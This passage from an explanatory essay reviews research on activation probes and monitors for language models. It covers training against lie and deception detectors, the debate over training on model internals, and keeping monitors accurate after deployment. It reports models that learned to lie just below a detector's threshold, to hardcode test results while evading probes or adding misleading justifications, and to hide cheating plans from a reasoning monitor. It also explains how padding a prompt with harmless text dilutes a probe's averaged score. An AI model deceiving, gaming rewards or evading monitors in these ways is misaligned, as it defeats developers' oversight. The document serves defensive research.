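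The model could not have evaded the detector by changing its activations, because the detector always used the original model's activations, so it had to find wording that the detector missed. In runs with a very weak KL anchor, every answer followed a template that opened with a note of caution and "Initial reports suggest". These answers misled the user and got past the detector. This is the closest parallel to algospeak in the training experiments, although no community had to learn the code.

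Three conditions favoured honesty:

- **A sensitive detector.** With a true positive rate of 95%, only 8% of the answers were lies. At 57%, the figure was 93%.
- **Little exploration.** With DPO, a method that learns from fixed pairs of answers, fewer than 25% of answers were lies at realistic detection rates.
- **A strong anchor to an honest model.** At a detection rate of about 70%, lying fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave raised β. At about 90%, the anchor made little difference.

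Reinforcement learning lets the model explore because it gets a result for every answer it tries, as Roblox users do for every spelling they try against the filter. A model trained on fixed pairs can't test its own variations, so its situation is closer to that of Weibo users.

Even in the model that lied 93% of the time, most lies still scored well above truthful answers, though just below the detector's threshold. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but raised more false alarms. Training had lowered the scores just enough to evade the detector.

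The experiment used a single dataset and models that already tended to be honest. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that a strong anchor is practical for the largest models, because developers increasingly train reasoning models with a weak one.

### Scores as rewards

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) studies cheating that arises without anyone writing the lies in advance. A model solves programming tasks and can pass the tests by hardcoding the expected results. The researchers used a deception probe's score as a penalty on the reward and found that training could have three outcomes. The model might stay honest. It might keep cheating while its activations changed so that the probe no longer detected the cheating. Or it might write deceptive text that didn't set off the probe, usually by adding a justification for the cheat.

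The activations changed in this way whether or not the researchers used the probe's score in training. Reinforcement learning had altered the model's representations as a side effect, which left the probe outdated. Using the score encouraged only the justifications. This is expected from the gradient formula, because policy gradient methods don't push the activations for a given text towards a lower score. A developer could therefore mistake ordinary drift for evasion, or overlook a monitor's decline because nobody had trained the model against it.

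A strong KL anchor and a strong penalty together led to honest models, though it is unclear how reliably. The researchers wrote in the conference abstract that these settings "reliably yield" honest models, but only that they "can yield" them in the version on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire (2026) used probes to reduce false claims in long answers. When a probe flagged a claim by Gemma 3 12B as probably false, the model could keep, retract or correct it. Another probe then estimated how well the retraction or correction had dealt with the error, and this estimate became part of the reward. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Using a large model with web search instead would have cost an estimated $344,000.

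During training, the reward probes used a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could not raise its reward by changing its own activations. The researchers also multiplied the probe's estimate by scores for readability and staying on topic, so nonsense earned little reward. The penalty in the ETH Zurich and Tübingen experiments had no such safeguard.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing made the rest of its answer more careful, which contributed another 35 points, and the corrections themselves contributed 13. Without inserted corrections, the trained system reduced false claims by 31%, about as much as the untrained model did with the monitor and inserted corrections.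 Much of the full reduction therefore depended on using the probe as a monitor as well as training on its score.

Prasad and colleagues found little sign of evasion. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not simply become vague. The reward probes also selected good corrections equally well using the trained model's activations, though the researchers checked this with only one seed. They conclude that learning to correct errors was easier for the model than fooling the probe, but acknowledge that more training could change this.

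One limitation is that Google's Gemini both labelled the examples for the probes and graded the final answers. The researchers checked many of its judgements by hand, but a consistent mistake by Gemini could raise both the reward and the final grade.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers can also monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised reasoning that showed a plan to cheat, and Cundy and Gleave report that the model's reasoning changed to avoid the monitor. Cundy and Gleave consider this similar to their own finding that some training methods encourage more sophisticated deception.

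Training can remove evidence of cheating more easily from a model's written reasoning than from its activations. A model can cheat without writing about it, so training can stop it from mentioning the cheating without stopping the cheating itself. But any information the model acts on has to stay somewhere in its activations, as explained in the previous section. A developer who refits probes therefore has a better chance of detecting the cheating than one who only has the text, provided they can still find the signal.

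### The dispute over training on internals

In March 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued against training models with interpretability, the study of their inner workings, and called the practice "the most forbidden technique". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, had given the main reason in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The post *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Yudkowsky and agrees that the practice deserves its bad reputation, but defends it under certain conditions.

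*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* argues that a model trained against its monitor can come to evade it without trying to hide anything. It compares training to natural selection. Training against the detector removes the bad behaviours it catches, while training for new abilities keeps producing others. Over many rounds, the behaviours that the detector misses accumulate. The post would still allow the practice if the company ran its safety evaluations on a version of the model from before such training and made that version equally available.

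Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended this research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026). Nanda argues that all training optimises for an imperfect measure of what developers want, and that whether activations are a worse measure than behaviour is an open empirical question. Activations may also reveal things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew someone was watching. Nanda doesn't claim that companies should already use internals to train their most advanced models.

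One commenter objected that developers need a detector they have never used in training. The commenter argued that developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and then its activations, but if they train on activations and the bad signal disappears, they have nothing left to check. Nanda replied that there are many ways to examine a model, so nonlinear probes or other tools may still work if linear probes stop working. Nanda also doubted that current tools are reliable enough for developers to lose much by training on them. However, monitors kept out of training can also fail, since *Neural Chameleons* shows that people can deliberately train a model to evade monitors that were not used in its training.

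Nanda expects training to take the easiest route to a lower loss. If a model can succeed at its task only by defeating the probe, the probe has to be extremely robust. If it can succeed just as well by behaving as the developer wants, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than that behaviour is to learn. This explains some of the differences between the experiments. Prasad and colleagues offered no reward for a false claim, while Cundy and Gleave rewarded an undetected lie twice as much as the truth. But removing the reward for bad behaviour isn't enough if the probe is very easy to defeat. The ETH Zurich and Tübingen experiments didn't reward harmful answers, and the model still evaded the frozen probes, because shifting its activations took less change than giving different answers.

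Nanda and the ETH Zurich and Tübingen researchers differ most over retraining probes. Nanda worries more about probes that developers regularly retrain than about frozen ones. A frozen probe breaks, but a developer can probably fit another. Repeated retraining might teach the model to represent things in ways that no probe can detect. A commenter replied that if a signal has moved several times and a new probe has found it each time, we should expect new probes to keep finding it. Nanda answered that continued retraining puts much more pressure on the model to become hard to probe, and that the model eventually will.

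The experiments released in September support Nanda's expectation about frozen probes. They don't support the worry about retrained ones, at least over 50 training steps. New linear probes still worked, although some later layers became harder to monitor in models trained against retrained probes. Fifty steps is a short run, and the researchers leave open what stronger optimization would do.

Another commenter thought rewards might be more dangerous than penalties, because a penalty breaks one particular probe, while rewards might teach the model a habit that works against many. The justifications in *The Obfuscation Atlas* make this plausible, since every probe on the model receives activations from the same misleading text. Refitting a probe may also help less in that case, because the signal has not simply moved to another direction.

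The dispute is hardest to settle for the behaviour that worries people most, a plan that never appears in the model's answers. In all these experiments, a judge could recognise the toxic reply, the lie or the cheat by reading the text, and so could tell whether the model had improved or had learned to evade the monitor. A developer who wants to train away a hidden plan doesn't have that check, and has few labelled examples for refitting a probe.

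## How monitors are kept accurate after deployment

A monitor can lose accuracy after deployment even if nobody trains the model against it, because users send messages unlike the training examples and developers adjust or replace the model. Google ran into the first problem with probes it built to detect requests for cyberattack help in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues reported that probes trained on short prompts failed on very long ones, and described how they responded.

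### Short harmful passages in long texts

A monitor that averages a probe's scores over all tokens can miss a short harmful passage in a long text. Suppose ten neighbouring tokens of a harmful request score 4 each, ordinary tokens score −1 each and the threshold is 0. In a 20-token message, the average is (40 − 10)/20 = 1.5, and the monitor raises an alarm. In a 1,000-token message, the average is (40 − 990)/1,000 = −0.95, and the monitor misses the same request. A user can therefore evade this monitor by pasting in enough harmless text, without rewording the request.

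Using the highest token score avoids this dilution, but then a single odd token can cause a false alarm. A compromise is to average over short stretches of text and use the highest of those averages:

| Message | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest average of ten neighbouring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in 20 tokens | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmful request in 1,000 tokens | −0.95 | 4 | 4 |
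| 1,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores 5 | −0.99 | 5 | −0.4 |

The risk that an odd token causes a false alarm grows with the length of the text. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a 100-token message has a 0.01% chance of causing a false alarm, but a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens.

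Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that uses stretches of ten tokens and learns how much weight to give each token within a stretch. They compared it with several alternatives, including attention probes, which learn such weights for the whole text. They made long prompts by combining short requests with code from public repositories.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
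|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, using only the highest scores | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The overall error covers nine kinds of test prompt and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. No detector was best on all nine. A linear probe that used the highest smoothed score missed 14% of the cyberattack requests hidden in stories, while the selected probe missed 42%. But it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

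### Varied training data

In the table, adding long prompts to the attention probe's training set reduced the share of long attacks it missed from 88% to 1.3%. It also made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations of million-token prompts don't fit in the processors' memory. The selected probe did nearly as well after training only on short texts, so changing how a probe combines its scores can partly replace training on long prompts.

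The training set also included ordinary traffic, plain attacks, and harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Some conversations became malicious only after several turns, and others discussed security at similar length but stayed harmless. Like the conflicting cases Klein used to choose between probes, these examples show when a probe is detecting only security vocabulary or long conversations.

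Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on data that differed from the training data. They took harmless training traffic from one Google product and test traffic from another, and kept existing jailbreaks (known tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) out of training. They conclude that a probe needs both a suitable way of combining scores and varied training data to work on unfamiliar inputs. However, they say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence.

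### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

A language model can check messages more flexibly than a probe, but running one on every message is expensive. A cascade uses the probe for clear cases and the language model for the rest. Google's version has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and applies this rule to the probe's score s:

- if s ≤ τ₁, treat the message as harmless
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, ask the language model
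- if s ≥ τ₂, treat the message as harmful

The average cost per message is

cost = c + qM

where c is the cost of the probe, M is the cost of the language model and q is the share of messages passed on. In Google's tests, the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model, so q determines nearly the whole cost.

The cascade had a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone when it passed 8% of messages on to the language model, although the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The 8% and the fiftieth probably describe different settings. If every message cost the same to check, passing on 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as checking them all, and a fiftieth would mean passing on 2%. Beyond a certain point, passing on more messages raised the error,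 so the probe's most confident verdicts seem to have been more reliable than the language model's verdicts on the same messages.

A cascade also makes small changes of wording less useful for evasion. A probe that blocks messages by itself needs a high threshold, but in a cascade τ₁ only decides which messages get a second check, so the developer can set it much lower. Slightly softer wording may bring a request below τ₂ but leave it above τ₁, so the language model still checks it.

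Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, has a single threshold for the probe. Exchanges below it pass, and exchanges above it go to a second classifier, a language model trained for the task. The probe therefore never blocks anything by itself. The system makes the final decision from a weighted sum of the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

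In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. The system used about 40 times less compute than running a language-model classifier on every exchange.

This probe monitors the reply as the model writes it, while Google's checks only the user's input. Each training label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give harmless openings high scores. Anthropic's researchers therefore weight each token's loss by e^z, where z is the probe's smoothed score at that token. A token that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3, so the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no penalty. The same weighting heavily penalises a high score in a harmless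 exchange.

Combining the probe with the language-model classifier worked better than using either alone. On about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, the scores of the probe and the classifier agreed less than the scores of two language-model classifiers did. A wording that fools one detector is therefore less likely to fool the other if the pair includes a probe than if both are language-model classifiers.

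Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, meaning a method that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. In an earlier cascade without probes, attackers found five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate we would expect 1.7 in 198,000, so finding only one isn't evidence that the probes made the system harder to defeat. But with probes the system used about an eighth of the compute, apparently without becoming weaker.

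Anthropic has also developed a tool that describes activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The method needs no labelled examples of bad behaviour. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

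Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey argues that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

### Adding new examples

A platform can add a new spelling to its keyword list as soon as it sees one example, and the change affects only texts that contain that spelling. To make a probe detect a new kind of request, a developer has to retrain it, which can change the score of every message. But the retrained probe may also detect related wordings that nobody has reported yet.

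In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested how well probes learn from one to ten positive examples. The probes had to detect either spam emails or dishonest answers on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure. They compared training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples with training on the same few positives and many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). For most of their probes, they gave the rarer class more weight. With ten spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, for instance, each spam email counts 175 times as much as an ordinary one.

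The extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. At a false positive rate of 1%, these probes caught 9 percentage points more of the spam and 3 points more of the dishonest answers. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives made little difference to AUROC. Adding negatives is convenient for developers, who have plenty of harmless messages but few examples of a new attack.

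Doubling the number of positive examples with spam written by a language model also improved the probes, about as much as doubling it with real spam. Generating 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the probes had begun to learn the style of the generated texts, which is another lexical cue.

Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that spam is an easy concept for a modern model, so these results may not extend to subtle deception. The probes trained on emails with extra negatives also caught 3 percentage points less spam in text messages than those trained on balanced data. Adding negatives from one source may therefore fit the probe more closely to that source and make it less useful elsewhere.

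### Moving a probe to a new model

A keyword list works with any model because it doesn't use the model's activations. A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, and an update can change what those activations represent. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, updated the models in 12 ways and tested the probes without changing them. The 2,520 test cases covered four monitoring tasks and six layers.

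| Update to the model | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% of cases | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantization is meant to preserve a model's behaviour while saving memory by storing its parameters with fewer digits. All the fine-tuning here used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, so even modest customisation can make a probe unreliable.

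The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, and 8% for a probe trained to distinguish requests a model should refuse from similar but harmless ones. Some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handle personal information, which may partly explain the 57% figure.

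The information had mostly moved, as in the earlier example of two swapped coordinates. In a sample of 42 cases, a probe fitted to the updated model typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In the swapped example, the map would swap the coordinates back.

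This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, out of 216 tested. Recovering half the lost AUROC counted as a repair, which is a lenient standard, but the probes for harmful requests and personal information recovered nearly all of it on average. The developer has to keep the old model, or at least its activations on the shared prompts, to fit the map.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found less damage to probes from much heavier training. It tested probes from four base models on two successors of each, a chat model and one trained on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. On XSTest prompts, the AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

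A rotation of this size reduces a probe's performance only slightly. If the two classes form equally wide, round clouds and the direction between them rotates by θ, the old probe keeps cos θ of the separation. A 30-degree rotation would leave 87% of the separation and lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.87. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88% to 98%, more than this calculation predicts, perhaps because some of the movement was in directions that don't affect the score.

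The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Duan's most stable probe also used XSTest prompts, and its median AUROC on them was 0.99 before any update. Some distinctions may survive training better than others. The study of successor models chose the best layer for each probe, while Duan tested six fixed layers and found failures concentrated in particular combinations of task and layer.

A monitor's old threshold can stop working even when its AUROC is stable. With the same threshold, the probes' false positive rate on harmless prompts that sound harmful rose from 29–42% on the base models to 38–68% on the reasoning models, an increase that AUROC alone would not have shown.

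Moving a probe between unrelated models is harder, because their activations may contain different numbers of values. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) replace each activation with its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example texts, or anchors. Suppose a message has the activation (1, 0) and two anchors have (1, 1) and (0, 1). The angles are 45 and 90 degrees. If another model swaps the coordinates, the message becomes (0, 1) and the anchors become (1, 1) and (1, 0), but the angles stay the same. A probe trained on angles can therefore work on both models without new labels.

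To avoid choosing matching layers, Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles. They then trained probes to predict whether a safety classifier would judge a model's reply unsafe. The AUROC for two sets of prompts was:

| Where the probe was tested | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| The model it was trained on | 0.949 | 0.875 |
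| Other models in the original group of six | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

The last three models come from families outside the original group. Their BeaverTails figures are uncertain because at most 4.8% of their replies were unsafe. But transfer also failed when probes were used to predict whether a model would solve a maths problem correctly. On GPT-OSS, a transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.52, while one trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.79. GPT-OSS's activations therefore contained the information, but the angles to the anchors did not encode it in the same way as in the other models.

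### Noticing a decline

Other Instagram users can see a post tagged "thygap" and report it. Usually nobody else reads a user's conversation with a chatbot, so a disguised request that gets past the monitor may go unreported. The number of alarms doesn't show how many harmful requests the monitor misses either, because a drop can mean that users are sending fewer of them or that the monitor is missing more.

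After a model update, the developer can rerun a fixed set of labelled prompts and compare the results with the old ones. Duan found no other way to be sure that a probe still worked. But a developer with many probes can choose which to check first. Duan trained a program to predict failures from information available before testing, such as the type of update and how well the probe separated the two classes in the original model. When the program selected 30% of the cases for checking, it found as many as 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods did.

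A fixed test set can't include wordings that users invent later. Checking a random sample of the messages a monitor passes helps only if harmful requests are fairly common. Suppose 100 out of a million messages are harmful and the monitor misses 20 of them. A reviewer who reads 10,000 random passed messages would find on average 0.2 of the missed ones, and would probably conclude that the monitor is working well.

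Developers therefore also look for new evasions themselves. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the company's continual attacks on its own safeguards, including a programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the programme's participants combined. It reported in October that it had reached the goal with an automated system. Each successful attack shows where a monitor fails, and developers can use it as a positive example to retrain the monitor before a malicious user finds the same wording.
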